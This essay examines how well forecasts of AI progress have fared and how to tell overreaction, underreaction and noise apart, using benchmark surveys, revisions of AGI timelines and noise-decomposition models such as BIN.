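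His forecasts about politics and culture did much worse. He expected a flood of AI propaganda, heavy AI censorship, and an internet split into separate worlds for each ideological group. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, finds the same contrast in *AI 2027*. The scenario's technical forecasts are roughly on track, but it predicted that China would centralise its AI labs by mid-2026, and DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete with one another. The AI Futures Project says the scenario's largest error was overestimating the public salience of AI, although it suspects it chose a poor survey question to measure this. AI Digest's respondents also expected too much public concern.

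Nardo's explanation is that a forecaster could predict technical progress by extending a straight line on a logarithmic graph, but there is no such line for politics. But Kokotajlo did extend a political trend. In 2021, it seemed to him that many technology companies were using moderation to favour the left. He expected them to do this more effectively with AI and expected conservatives to leave for their own platforms, but the companies changed course.

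Kokotajlo sometimes expected too little of politics and too much of technology, so his essay doesn't support a rule that people err the other way. He predicted American restrictions on chip exports to China for mid-2024, but Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* points out that they came in late 2022. Some of his physical and technical forecasts were too optimistic. He thought the chip shortage would ease in 2024 as new factories opened, but it got worse. But he expected hundreds of millions of people to talk regularly to chatbots in 2026, and he now puts the number in the billions.

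It's also hard to know how much to conclude from this record. Many of the claims are too vague to score, as Kokotajlo himself says of the one about chip factories. He is unsure even about the propaganda, since the people running bot networks don't publish their results. People also return to this essay because so much of it came true. Stories from 2021 that went wrong get less attention, so we can't judge from this essay how accurate such stories usually are.

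### Company leaders' deadlines

Todd found that company leaders were almost the only group to expect too much over the past 18 months, and they overshot only slightly. He suggests that when a leader said something would happen in six months, a listener should have assumed it would take six to 18.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Intelligibberish's *The Prediction Reckoning* (2026) grades this as a clear miss, but its main comparison is Google's statement that AI generated more than 25% of the company's own code. Whether the forecast missed depends partly on whose code Amodei meant. Under Todd's rule, the deadline would be September 2026.

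Elon Musk has pushed back his predicted dates for advanced AI as they approached. In May 2024 he expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people at any mental task, the following year. According to Gizmodo's *Big Tech Says Superintelligent AI Is in Sight. The Average Expert Disagrees*, he said late in 2024 that AI would be more intelligent than any single human by the end of 2025. By June 2026, *Situational Awareness a Two Year Scorecard* listed his date for AGI as the end of 2026. Adding a year to each prediction wouldn't have reliably corrected it, because the size of the error depends on how early he made the prediction. Counting every repetition as a separate miss would also exaggerate the evidence, since the repetitions may all express one belief.

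Some of the best-known predictions aren't due yet. Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would be broadly better than almost all humans at almost all things by 2026 or 2027. Sam Altman of OpenAI expected AGI before the end of Donald Trump's presidency, in January 2029. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tried to define that precisely and gave it a chance of about 6%. The predictions with the shortest deadlines come due first and also tend to be the boldest, so a tally made today probably makes AI company leaders look more over-optimistic than a final tally will.

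A leader's bold prediction can also be right. Todd names Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few people who foresaw AI's progress in mathematics. The AI critic Gary Marcus called Schmidt's forecast "pure fantasy" when Schmidt made it in July 2025.

Lists of failed predictions leave out such cases by design. Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* has 44 statements, 23 of them from 1950 to 2015. It doesn't count successes, so it can't show how often people expected too much. It includes predictions by some of the field's founders, such as Marvin Minsky and Herbert Simon. In 1957 Simon predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. No computer beat the reigning champion in a match until 1997, so the error was about −30 years. The AI researchers surveyed in 2024 were wrong about unsolved mathematics problems by nearly as much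 in the other direction.

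## Overreaction and underreaction to new evidence

When an AI system sets a record on a mathematics benchmark, most people who follow the field raise their forecasts for next year's scores. Economists have two tests for whether they raise them too much or too little. One checks whether revisions to forecasts predict the errors that remain, which requires knowing the outcomes. The other compares how much a forecast moves with how much uncertainty it removes, and it can be used before the outcome is known.

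### Comparing revisions with errors

Olivier Coibion and Yuriy Gorodnichenko set out the first test in 2015, and it has become the main one, as Frank, Gao and Yang (2025) explain in *Behavioral Machine Learning?*. It fits a straight line that predicts the error from the revision:

error = γ₀ + γ × revision + residual

The revision is the new forecast minus the old one, and the error is the outcome minus the new forecast. Suppose a forecaster raises her forecast of a benchmark score from 40% to 46%, and the outcome is 50%. Her revision is +6 points and her error is +4. If her upward revisions are usually followed by positive errors and her downward revisions by negative ones, the slope γ of error on revision is positive, which indicates underreaction. If she had instead raised her forecast to 55%, her revision would have been +15 and her error −5. If her revisions usually overshot like this,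 γ would be negative, which indicates overreaction.

A constant bias affects only the intercept, γ₀. Without noise, the slope equals −θ/(1 + θ), where θ measures misreaction. The forecaster who stopped at 46% used 60% of the evidence, so her θ is −0.4. The slope is therefore 0.67, which means she should have moved another two thirds of a point for every point she moved.

### How noise imitates overreaction

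Suppose an optimistic mood leads her to add 5 points to her second forecast. Her revision is then 5 points higher and her error 5 points lower. If she is in a pessimistic mood instead, her revision is lower and her error higher. Noise in the latest forecast therefore pushes the slope down, even if she reacts perfectly to evidence.

The earlier invented example shows how large this effect can be. The forecaster underreacts with θ = −0.4, the evidence has a variance of 225, and her noise has a variance of 64. If she forecasts each benchmark twice, once before seeing any of the evidence and once after seeing all of it, with fresh noise each time, the covariance between her revisions and her errors is 0.4 × 0.6 × 225 − 64 = −10. The variance of her revisions is 0.36 × 225 + 64 + 64 = 209, so the slope is −10/209, or about −0.05.

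| Invented forecaster | Slope of errors on revisions |
| --- | --- |
| Underreacts by 40%, no noise | 0.67 |
| Reacts correctly, with noise | −0.18 |
| Underreacts by 40%, with noise | −0.05 |
| Average of 25 who underreact, with independent noise | 0.60 |

By this test, a person who ignores 40% of the evidence seems to overreact slightly. Only noise that changes between the two forecasts has this effect. If she is always 5 points too optimistic about a particular benchmark, the 5 points cancel out of the revision.

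A second forecaster can solve the problem. If two people have the same θ and independent noise, the covariance between one person's errors and the other's revisions is 54, and noise doesn't reduce it. Dividing 54 by the covariance between their revisions, 81, gives the correct slope of 0.67. If they share some of their noise, the slope will again be too low.

Professional forecasts can contain noise of this size. In *Noise in Expectations*, De Silva and Thesmar (2021) compared the median stock analyst's forecasts of American companies' earnings from 1990 to 2020 with machine-learning forecasts based on accounts and share prices. They split the difference in accuracy into noise, bias and the analysts' extra information, and found that noise was about 60% as large as bias. They count all predictable error as bias, which includes misreaction as well as a constant tendency to forecast too high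 or too low.

The analysts beat the machine forecasts one year ahead but lost to them two and three years ahead. Their extra information was worth about the same at every horizon, but noise and bias grew with the horizon. At three years, noise was about 1.5 times as large as the information advantage, and bias was more than twice as large as that advantage. Having more analysts reduced the noise in the median forecast but didn't eliminate it. Frank and colleagues note that short-lived noise like this produces negative slopes in the revision test. AI forecasters often look decades ahead and rarely find out whether they were right, so a negative slope in their forecasts could come from noise and would be weak evidence of overreaction.

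Frank and colleagues point out that noise in the evidence can have the same effect as noise in the forecaster. They ran the revision test on machine-learning forecasts of company earnings. The slope was near zero for forecasts one year ahead but showed strong overreaction two years ahead. Human analysts underreacted somewhat at one year, and their slope was close to zero at two. The machine-learning forecasts failed the test as badly as the analysts' forecasts did, but their mean squared error from 1986 to 2019 was 7% lower.

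They explain the slope by two opposing effects. The programs are designed to respond less to each signal than a simple calculation would suggest, which limits the damage from random fluctuations in the data and raises the slope. But when a signal contains an error, a program's forecast still moves partway towards it and later has to move back, which lowers the slope. The forecaster in their model uses only the most recent signal. If she also made the best use of earlier signals, she would be misled less, and without the deliberately weaker response her revisions would not predict her errors at all. Part of the apparent overreaction therefore comes from ignoring older evidence, as a person would do by basing an AI forecast only on the latest model release.

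### Movement and uncertainty

Ned Augenblick and Matthew Rabin's test relies on the fact that a rational forecaster can't predict her own next revision. If she expected to raise a probability tomorrow, she should raise it today. They show that the expected squared movement in her probability must equal the expected fall in her uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p) for a probability p.

If a question resolves immediately after a forecast of 20%, the forecast moves by 0.8 if the event happens and by 0.2 if it doesn't. The squared movements are 0.64 and 0.04, so the expected squared movement is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. The uncertainty also falls by 0.16, from 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 to zero.

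Overreaction adds movement that removes no uncertainty. Suppose a forecaster starts at 50% and receives news, equally likely to be good or bad, that warrants a move to 60% or 40%, but she moves to 80% or 20%. Her squared movement is 0.09 and her stated uncertainty also falls by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16, so the overreaction is not yet visible. But after good news the event happens only 60% of the time. When the question resolves, her expected squared movement is 0.6 × 0.04 + 0.4 × 0.64 = 0.28, though she has only 0.16 of uncertainty left. Her total expected squared movement is therefore 0.37, while the uncertainty she removes is 0.25.

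The test is much worse at catching underreaction. If she moved to 55% or 45%, her total movement would be 0.245, only 0.005 less than it should be. A forecaster who ignored the news and stayed at 50% until the question resolved would pass, with a total movement of exactly 0.25.

Like the revision test, it also makes noise look like overreaction, because each random change moves the forecast away and back again without reducing uncertainty.

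In March 2023 an analyst calculated movement and uncertainty reduction for the crowd's forecasts on 5,335 Metaculus questions, 199 of them about AI. Only 50 of the AI questions had resolved, but the equality should hold between any two dates, so the analyst included the open ones too. The analyst used only the second half of each question's life, assuming that the crowd's early forecasts were less reliable. This leaves out some of the period in which people first react to news.

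On the AI questions, squared movement averaged 0.0219 and uncertainty reduction averaged 0.0144. Movement was therefore about 52% higher than expected under rational updating, compared with 25% higher on all questions. This points towards overreaction or noise, but the evidence is too weak to rule out that the crowd updated rationally.

The analyst based that conclusion on an average p-value of 0.41 across the AI questions. An average p-value is a poor test because an excess too small to detect on any single question could still be clear across all of them. The average z-score, which measures each question's excess in standard errors, is more useful. It was 0.105, but with 199 independent questions it would have to exceed about 0.14 to be statistically significant, so the conclusion still holds. The threshold would be higher if the questions tended to move together.

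The excess is also small enough that noise could explain all of it. If Metaculus recorded the crowd's forecast on 45 dates in the second half of a question's life, random variation of about one percentage point at each date would produce the entire excess of 0.0075.

Questions with more excess movement also had worse Brier scores. The correlation was 0.36 across 33 resolved AI questions and 0.26 across 1,374 questions on all subjects. This doesn't show that updating made the forecasts worse. The correlation would appear even if each revision was an improvement, because a surprising event moves the forecast a long way and also worsens the score of every forecast made before it.

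### Before and after o3

OpenAI's announcement of its o3 model in December 2024 was nearly an experiment on how forecasters react to new evidence. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that AI Digest's survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025, so some people answered before the announcement and others after it. The model scored 24% on FrontierMath, where the previous record was 2%. This score was already higher than the median pre-announcement forecast for the end of 2025.

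Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares the forecasts made before and after the announcement with the eventual score of 40.7%. The median was around 30 points too low before the announcement and around 10 points too high after it. It rose by about 40 points when 30 would have been right, so the group overreacted by about a third. Even so, the squared error of the median fell from about 900 to 100, so a forecaster who refused to react because people tend to overreact would have done far worse.

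The two groups consisted of different people. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* counts 138 forecasters before the announcement and 275 after it. If the later group was already more optimistic about AI, part of the 40-point difference reflects who answered rather than a reaction to the announcement. There is also only one outcome to judge the forecasts against. If the best score had reached 50%, the later median would have been almost exactly right. The Epoch AI analyst had expected more than 50% and thought even 75% was a reasonable forecast.

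Some of the overreaction probably came from respondents relying on the 24% score from OpenAI's own testing. The survey resolved on Epoch AI's results, which are often lower, and o3 scored at most 18.7% in Epoch AI's tests. If respondents added a fixed number of points to the starting score, this difference of about 5 points would explain half the overshoot.

The same thing happened on SWE-Bench Verified, the set of software problems. OpenAI reported 71.7% for o3, but Binksmith and colleagues later explained that this was the best of five attempts, while the survey counted only single attempts. The single-attempt record rose from 55% to 62% in December and reached 70% by May 2025. A respondent who started from 71.7% in December was therefore about 10 points too high, and the median forecast for the end of the year was about 7 points too high. Other respondents still started from 55%, probably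 because the organisers took several weeks to update the figures in the survey.

A smaller group on Metaculus seems to have gone further. In early 2025, the *AI 2025 Forecasting Survey* on Metaculus showed a forecast of 65.7% for FrontierMath, 25 points too high. But only 15 people contributed, and the page doesn't show what they expected before o3.

How much forecasters should have reacted also depended on the benchmark. The forecasts Ajeya Cotra registered a week before the o3 announcement were too high on almost every benchmark except FrontierMath, according to her review on Planned Obsolescence. Raising them all in response to o3 would have corrected one large error and made several smaller ones worse. Forecasters also sometimes underreact to a surprising score. When Minerva reached 50% on MATH in 2022, superforecasters initially raised their forecasts too little.

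### Runs and reversals in long-range forecasts

Forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people at everything have changed a great deal. Nobody can yet compare them with an outcome, but the pattern of revisions offers some clues about how forecasters respond to evidence. A run of revisions in one direction suggests underreaction, since a forecaster who responds to only part of the evidence and takes in the rest later will tend to revise the same way again. If she responds too strongly, her next revision will tend to go back, so a reversal suggests overreaction.

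Repeated revisions in one direction don't prove underreaction, and reversals don't prove overreaction, because the evidence itself can arrive in runs or change direction. Two pieces of good news in a row will move a rational forecaster the same way twice, and if new results then contradict them, she should move back. If the direction of each revision were as unpredictable as a coin toss, half of all consecutive pairs would be reversals on average.

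A median date can also move without overreaction or underreaction. Suppose a forecaster thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI) has the same chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already, and her median is ten years away. If a year passes without AGI, her median is still ten years away, so the date becomes a year later. A gradual drift towards later dates is therefore weaker evidence of either error than a run of moves towards earlier ones. The probability of AGI by a fixed year doesn't have this problem, because a rational forecaster doesn't expect it to drift, but people usually publish medians.

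#### ESPAI and the expert panel

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI recorded one of the largest single-year changes in a forecast. In 2022, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2060. In 2023, that date was 2047, 13 years earlier. OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4 between the two surveys, so respondents had plenty of new evidence.

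The distribution behind the date was very wide, and a moderate change in the early probabilities can move the midpoint of such a distribution by many years, so a thirteen-year shift isn't necessarily an overreaction to one year's news. The respondents also changed between the surveys, so the difference isn't the kind of revision that either test requires. On one task, the next change was probably in the wrong direction. The median date for solving a famous mathematics problem went from 2050 in the 2023 survey to about 2054 in the 2024 one, but Todd notes that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026.

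The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked the same panellists in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026 to estimate how important AI would be by 2040, using a scale devised by the writer Nate Silver. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, and level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity. Level 9 includes agriculture, and level 10 includes the rise of humans.

| Average forecast level | 2025 | 2026 | Change |
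| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

The averages for experts and superforecasters come from the 264 of them who answered both times. The Forecasting Research Institute also reports that 15% of participants moved up by more than one level and 11% moved down by more than one. If the individual changes followed a bell curve, those shares would imply a standard deviation of about 0.9 levels, which is more than twice the superforecasters' average change and more than four times the experts'.

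So over the same nine months of news, some people raised their answers sharply and others lowered theirs sharply. They may have read the news differently, but noise would produce the same pattern. An analyst with the individual answers could check whether the people who lowered theirs had given unusually high answers the first time. If noise had inflated those first answers, the second ones would tend to be lower even without any news.

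Superforecasters moved almost twice as far as experts, which halved the gap between the two groups. If they kept moving towards the experts in later surveys, their revisions would be predictable, which would be a sign of underreaction. One revision isn't enough to tell, and the question they were forecasting won't have an answer until 2040.

#### The AI Futures Project's dates

The longest public series of revisions comes from two members of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists their median dates for AGI, which the group now defines as AI that can match the best human specialists in almost every kind of mental work. The last row of the table applies the shift of about 1.5 years that the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports for both forecasters.

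| Date of forecast | Daniel Kokotajlo | Eli Lifland |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| July 2022 | 2029 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| December 2024 | 2027 | 2032 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Lifland moved his date earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, by 29 years in total. This looks like underreaction, and part of his explanation supports that. In 2021 he discounted short timelines because he thought people interested in AI safety were selected for believing in them. He moved his date ten years earlier in July 2022, after badly underestimating scores on MATH and MMLU, and another 12 years earlier by January 2024. But he attributes some of the 12-year move to GPT-4, which OpenAI didn't release until March 2023. He also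 thinks his move in mid-2024 came partly from spending time with people who had shorter timelines, and it is hard to tell whether they gave him new evidence or just influenced him.

In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?*, Wiblin (2026) describes how many people became excited about reasoning models such as o3 early in 2025 and then grew doubtful. They had hoped that training models on mathematics and code would also make them good at tasks that are harder to check, such as booking a flight, but it mostly didn't. Analysts also concluded that more than two thirds of the improvement came from giving models longer to think, and companies couldn't afford to keep increasing that time at the same rate.

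Over the year, the Metaculus forecast for AGI moved from July 2031 to November 2033. A year of waiting could account for 12 of those 28 months if the crowd saw the same chance of arrival every year. There were several good reasons for the other 16 months. But Wiblin wasn't confident in his own explanation, because AI companies had repeatedly found something new to scale up when an old method stopped producing gains.

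The AI Futures Project moved some of its forecasts later because it fixed mistakes in its own model. It lists corrections to the model among the reasons for Lifland's revision in July 2025. According to Wiblin, the first version of the model also didn't account for improvements getting harder to find as AI advances, and including this moved the dates back by one to two years. Because these changes corrected earlier mistakes, an analyst who treats every revision as a response to new evidence will misread them.

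The forecasts changed direction again in April 2026, when Kokotajlo's median for an automated coder moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Lifland's moved from early 2032 to mid-2030. An automated coder is AI so useful that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code. The AI Futures Project explained that newly tested models had continued the fast growth in METR's time horizons. Kokotajlo cut his estimate of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also lowered the horizon he thought an automated coder would need, from three years to one, because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Test results supported the first change, but the second relied on his judgment, which leaves more room for noise.

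By August the medians were November 2027 and January 2030. In November, Lifland and colleagues estimated that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. Less than three months earlier, they had put the chance of that below 4% even in their most aggressive model. Kokotajlo had also given a 50% chance that an AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the forecasters on the team thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slowed development.

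The return to earlier dates suggests that the doubts of 2025 were excessive. So does the AI Futures Project's finding in February 2026 that progress was at 65% of the pace in *AI 2027*. At that pace, the project said, an automated coder would arrive in 2028, earlier than Kokotajlo's January median of late 2029. But the November revision could also be an overreaction. It relied heavily on METR's estimate that Anthropic was advancing about twice as fast as it had historically. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and a figure near 1.3 would remove much of the reason for the revision.

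Overall, though, Kokotajlo usually moved his date in the same direction as the time before. He changed it 11 times between 2018 and November 2026, first four times earlier, then four times later, then three times earlier again. He therefore reversed direction twice out of a possible ten times, whereas coin tosses would produce five reversals on average and two or fewer only about 5% of the time. By this count, he looks more prone to underreaction than overreaction.

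The count isn't a fair test, because a forecaster who often states his date will split one change of mind into several small moves in the same direction. Three of Kokotajlo's four moves towards later dates fell between August 2025 and January 2026. Several early entries were also reconstructed from related forecasts, such as a probability for 2040. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues announced that from then on their dates would assume development as fast as technically feasible, which some earlier dates may not have done.

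The size of the changes doesn't show whether forecasters overreacted either. In August, Lifland's 80% interval for an automated coder ran from June 2027 to October 2070, according to Lifland and colleagues. A change of two or three years in the median is small compared with that 43-year range. The movement test shows roughly when swings become suspicious. Suppose a forecaster's probability of AGI by 2030 falls from 50% to 30% and then returns to 50%. Her squared movement is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08, and she is as uncertain as when she began. For a rational forecaster who starts at 50%, total squared movement averages 0.25 by the time the question resolves. One such swing is therefore unremarkable, but four would total 0.32 and be hard to defend.

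### Halfway between two trends

In early 2025, Benjamin Todd habitually forecast halfway between the old trend and the faster new one. This shows why it can be hard to tell, even after the outcome is known, whether a forecaster overreacted or underreacted to new evidence.

Suppose the old trend implies that a benchmark score will rise by 10 points and the new trend implies 20. Todd raises his forecast from 10 to 15, and the score rises by 20. His revision and his error are both +5, so the revision test gives a slope of 1, as if he had revised half as much as he should have. If progress had returned to the old trend, his error would have been −5 and the slope −1, as if he shouldn't have revised at all. But if the two trends were equally likely, the errors average to zero and 15 was the right forecast. Adding more benchmarks doesn't help much, because the same change of trend affected them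 all.

But Todd says he also paid too little attention to the chance that progress would speed up further. If he had given 40% to each of the old and new trends and 20% to a rise of 30 points, his average would have been 18 instead of 15. In this example, he would have underreacted by 3 points, and the remaining 2 points of his error would have been chance.

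## Noise between forecasters and within them

Noise can make a forecaster seem to overreact to news, so an analyst needs to measure noise separately. This requires comparing several forecasts of the same thing, but those forecasts can also differ for other reasons.

Forecasts vary in ways unrelated to the outcome for three main reasons. First, people have stable leanings, so one panellist may expect faster progress than another on every benchmark, whatever the evidence. Second, the same person answers differently on different occasions, and might say 60% on Monday but 55% on Thursday with no news in between. Third, answers shift with the wording of a question, even among people who know the same things.

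A forecaster's stable leaning can count as bias or noise, depending on whose forecasts the analyst is scoring. If one person always forecasts 6 points too low, that is her bias. In a survey, only the average leaning is bias, and the differences around it are noise that depends on who happened to answer. Differences in question wording also add noise between surveys, but within a survey that uses only one wording, the wording shifts everyone's answers in the same direction and acts as bias.

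Each source needs a different remedy. In the invented benchmark example, the noise had a variance of 64. Suppose 36 of that comes from stable leanings, 16 from the occasion and 12 from the wording:

| Forecasts averaged | Leanings | Occasion | Wording | Total variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One person, asked once | 36 | 16 | 12 | 64 |
| One person, asked 16 times | 36 | 1 | 12 | 49 |
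| 16 people, same wording | 2.25 | 1 | 12 | 15.25 |
| 16 people, spread over four wordings | 2.25 | 1 | 3 | 6.25 |

Asking one person repeatedly reduces error only a little, even if she forgets her earlier answers each time. Asking more people reduces it much more, but doesn't remove the effect of the question's wording. No AI survey appears to have asked the same people the same question twice within a few days, which would be the simplest way to measure how much a person's answers vary from one occasion to the next.

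### Why disagreement is not itself noise

*Bias, Information, Noise* (Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues, 2021) uses two tosses of a fair coin to show that forecasts can vary for good reasons. A forecaster has to state the probability that both tosses land heads. If she sees neither toss, she should always answer 25%. If she sees the first toss, she should answer 50% after heads and 0% after tails. Her forecasts now vary with the outcome, and her expected Brier score improves from 0.1875 to 0.125.

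Another forecaster sees two tosses but doesn't realise that one is irrelevant. He answers 100% if both are heads and 0% otherwise. His forecasts have a variance of 0.1875, but their covariance with the outcome is only 0.0625, so the remaining 0.125 is noise. He has as much relevant information as the first forecaster, yet his expected Brier score is 0.25, twice hers and worse than always answering 25%.

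Now suppose two people each see a different one of the relevant tosses, one heads and one tails. The person who saw heads answers 50% and the other answers 0%. They disagree, but neither forecast contains any noise. Their average is 25%, although their combined information shows that the answer is no. Over many rounds, averaging improves their Brier score from 0.125 to about 0.094, while sharing what they saw would reduce it to zero. An analyst who treats all disagreement as noise will therefore overestimate the noise and may overlook useful information.

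### How the BIN model separates the parts

Satopää and colleagues' BIN model needs probability forecasts from two groups of people on the same yes-or-no questions, along with the outcomes. It assumes that each event depends on a hidden total, Z*, which adds up everything that makes the event more or less likely, including things that haven't happened yet. The event happens if the total is above zero. Each forecaster has her own reading of the total, Z. The model then defines:

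bias = average of Z − average of Z*

information = covariance of Z and Z*

noise = variance of Z − covariance of Z and Z*

The total has a variance of 1, so information ranges from 0 for someone who knows nothing to 1 for someone who knows everything. A positive bias means the forecasts are too high, which is the opposite of the sign convention used for errors in AI progress.

Nobody can observe the total or the readings, so researchers use a statistical program to find values of the three quantities that fit the forecasts and outcomes. If the average probability people give is higher than the share of events that happen, that indicates bias. If they give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't, that indicates information. Scatter beyond what that information would justify counts as noise.

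This works only if forecasters don't know how noisy or biased they are. The model assumes that each person turns her reading into a probability as if it contained no error:

p = Φ(Z / √(1 − information))

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve below a given value. A forecaster who knew about her noise would make her forecasts more cautious. Her record would then look exactly like that of someone with less information and no noise, and the program couldn't tell them apart.

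The model also assumes that questions are independent. In Satopää and colleagues' geopolitical data, forecasts on pairs of questions had an average correlation of only 0.12. They also ran the program on simulated data with some dependence between questions, and it still recovered the true values reasonably well. The assumption would be harder to defend for AI benchmarks, since one new AI system can raise the scores on many of them at once.

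BIN's three parts don't match the four-part formula for squared error. The model has no separate term for chance, because it counts anything that nobody could have known as missing information. It also has no term for misreaction, so it counts overconfidence as noise, while underreaction can make noise look smaller than it is. In the invented benchmark example, the forecasts had a variance of 145 and a covariance of 135 with the outcomes. BIN would subtract the covariance from the variance and get a noise variance of 10 instead of 64. Because the model estimates a single bias for each group, it also counts stable differences between the group's members as noise.

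### Training, teams and superforecasters

Satopää and colleagues applied the model to the Good Judgment Project, whose volunteers forecast world events from 2011 to 2015 in a tournament sponsored by an American intelligence research agency. They used questions that stayed open for at most 180 days, and worded every outcome so that "yes" meant a change from the status quo. The main results use forecasts from 30 days before each question resolved.

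The organisers had randomly assigned some people to a short course in probability and some to teams that debated their forecasts online. Each year they also selected the most accurate 2% as superforecasters and put them in teams together.

| Groups compared | Bias | Information | Noise | Brier score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrained and trained individuals | 0.46 → 0.45 | 0.34 → 0.34 | 0.91 → 0.70 | 0.21 → 0.19 |
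| Trained individuals and trained teams | 0.42 → 0.31 | 0.31 → 0.45 | 0.77 → 0.54 | 0.19 → 0.14 |
| Trained teams and superforecasters | 0.22 → −0.09 | 0.44 → 0.60 | 0.65 → 0.28 | 0.14 → 0.08 |

The estimates for trained teams differ between rows because the comparisons use different sets of questions.

The course taught people to look up how often similar events had happened and warned them about common biases. Yet for individuals, nearly all of the improvement came from lower noise. Satopää and colleagues suspect that the course helped people use the probability scale more consistently. A forecast of 95% implies odds of 19 to 1, while 90% implies only 9 to 1, and untrained people may not appreciate the difference.

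Working in teams reduced noise and bias and increased information. Superforecasters had less noise and more information than ordinary trained teams, and probably less bias. About half of their advantage over untrained individuals came from lower noise. They still showed some bias, tending to push their forecasts too close to zero in roughly the last ten days before a question resolved, perhaps because small gains on many questions could win them first place.

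Satopää and colleagues attribute about 50% of an ordinary forecaster's Brier score to noise, and roughly a quarter each to bias and missing information. The benefit of removing one part depends on which others have already been removed, so they averaged the results over all six possible orders. If we put their estimates for untrained individuals into the model's formula, removing noise alone would lower the score by about 40%.

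The model doesn't fit perfectly, since the same formula implies a Brier score of about 0.24 for those individuals and their actual score was 0.21. Satopää and colleagues also acknowledge that the noise term could include systematic errors that the model misses. But the actual score alone shows that these people forecast badly. About 19% of the events happened, so they would have scored better, at about 0.15, by giving every event a 19% chance.

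### Noise in inflation forecasts

Juodis and Kučinskas define noise more narrowly. They give the example of Bob, whose view of the economy depends on whether his football team won the day before. They follow the same people for years, so they can separate such swings from each person's habits.

Juodis and Kučinskas therefore describe each forecast as

forecast = personal constant + personal response to shared movements + noise

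The simplest version of the method estimates the first two parts by comparing each person's forecasts with the average forecast over time. Suppose an economist always starts half a point above the average and reacts 20% more strongly than others to every change. The method counts only unexplained departures from a person's habits as noise, so her forecasts contain none. They differ from everyone else's, but her habits predict them exactly.

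Those departures could still contain private information, so Juodis and Kučinskas tested whether the estimated noise predicted actual inflation. The relationship was statistically significant for 2% to 5% of the 141 forecasters, depending on how far ahead they were forecasting. Chance alone would produce about 5%, so there is little sign that private information is being misclassified as noise.

Noise made up an estimated 10% to 30% of an individual forecaster's mean squared error across all horizons. Forecasters who were noisy at one horizon tended to be noisy at the others. Some of the noise may come from trouble expressing an opinion as a number, since a survey can't distinguish a wavering opinion from a steady one reported carelessly.

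The lower figure doesn't prove that economists are less noisy than the Good Judgment volunteers, because the two measures of noise differ. Juodis and Kučinskas count personal habits as bias and exclude moods that affect everyone at once, while differences in personal habits count as noise in the BIN model.

Neither result is about AI. The Good Judgment questions resolved within six months, and inflation forecasters answer almost the same question every quarter and soon learn how accurate they were. AI panellists often answer a new question about a distant year and may wait a decade for the result. AI forecasts could well be noisier, but nobody seems to have measured this.

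### Disagreement among AI forecasters

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament offers indirect evidence of noise, because combining forecasts made them more accurate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that taking the median of participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation. If individual scores followed a bell curve, an improvement of that size would move a forecaster from the middle of the field to the 84th percentile.

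Lower noise probably explains some of that gain, but a median also cancels opposite biases and combines different information. The figure covers all 38 resolved questions, including those on nuclear weapons and renewable energy, so it may not hold for AI alone. The median still didn't beat a simple extrapolation of current trends. Both superforecasters and experts underestimated AI progress, and averaging within each group could not cancel that error.

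The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has published a more direct measure of disagreement. For many questions, panellists give a median and a range that they think has a 50% chance of containing the outcome. The organisers fit a probability distribution to each person's answers and combine the distributions. They then split the total variance in two:

total variance = variance between experts' average forecasts + average variance of each expert's own distribution

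Suppose one expert expects 10% and another 30%, and each has a standard deviation of 10 points. The variance between the experts and the variance within each expert are then both 100, so disagreement and uncertainty each account for half of the total. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* reports a similar split, attributing 51% of the variation across questions to disagreement between experts and 49% to uncertainty within each expert. For the public, uncertainty accounted for only 37%.

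The split varied by question. For the share of American work hours in which people will use generative AI, experts' own uncertainty made up 65% of the variance for 2025 and 53% for 2030. For the share of new-drug sales in 2027 that will come from drugs discovered with AI, their own uncertainty made up only 41%.

Neither an expert's stated uncertainty nor the disagreement between experts measures noise. An expert's uncertainty is the width of the range she states. She might state the same wide range every time she is asked, while another expert might give narrow ranges that shift a lot from week to week. Disagreement between experts includes noise, but also stable leanings and differences in information.

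Some disagreement about AI clearly comes from differences in belief rather than noise. Karger and Kuusela (2026) find that experts disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they have different beliefs about how highly capable systems would affect the economy, and less because they disagree about how fast AI will progress. Two economists could therefore expect equally capable systems in 2030 and still make very different forecasts of growth.

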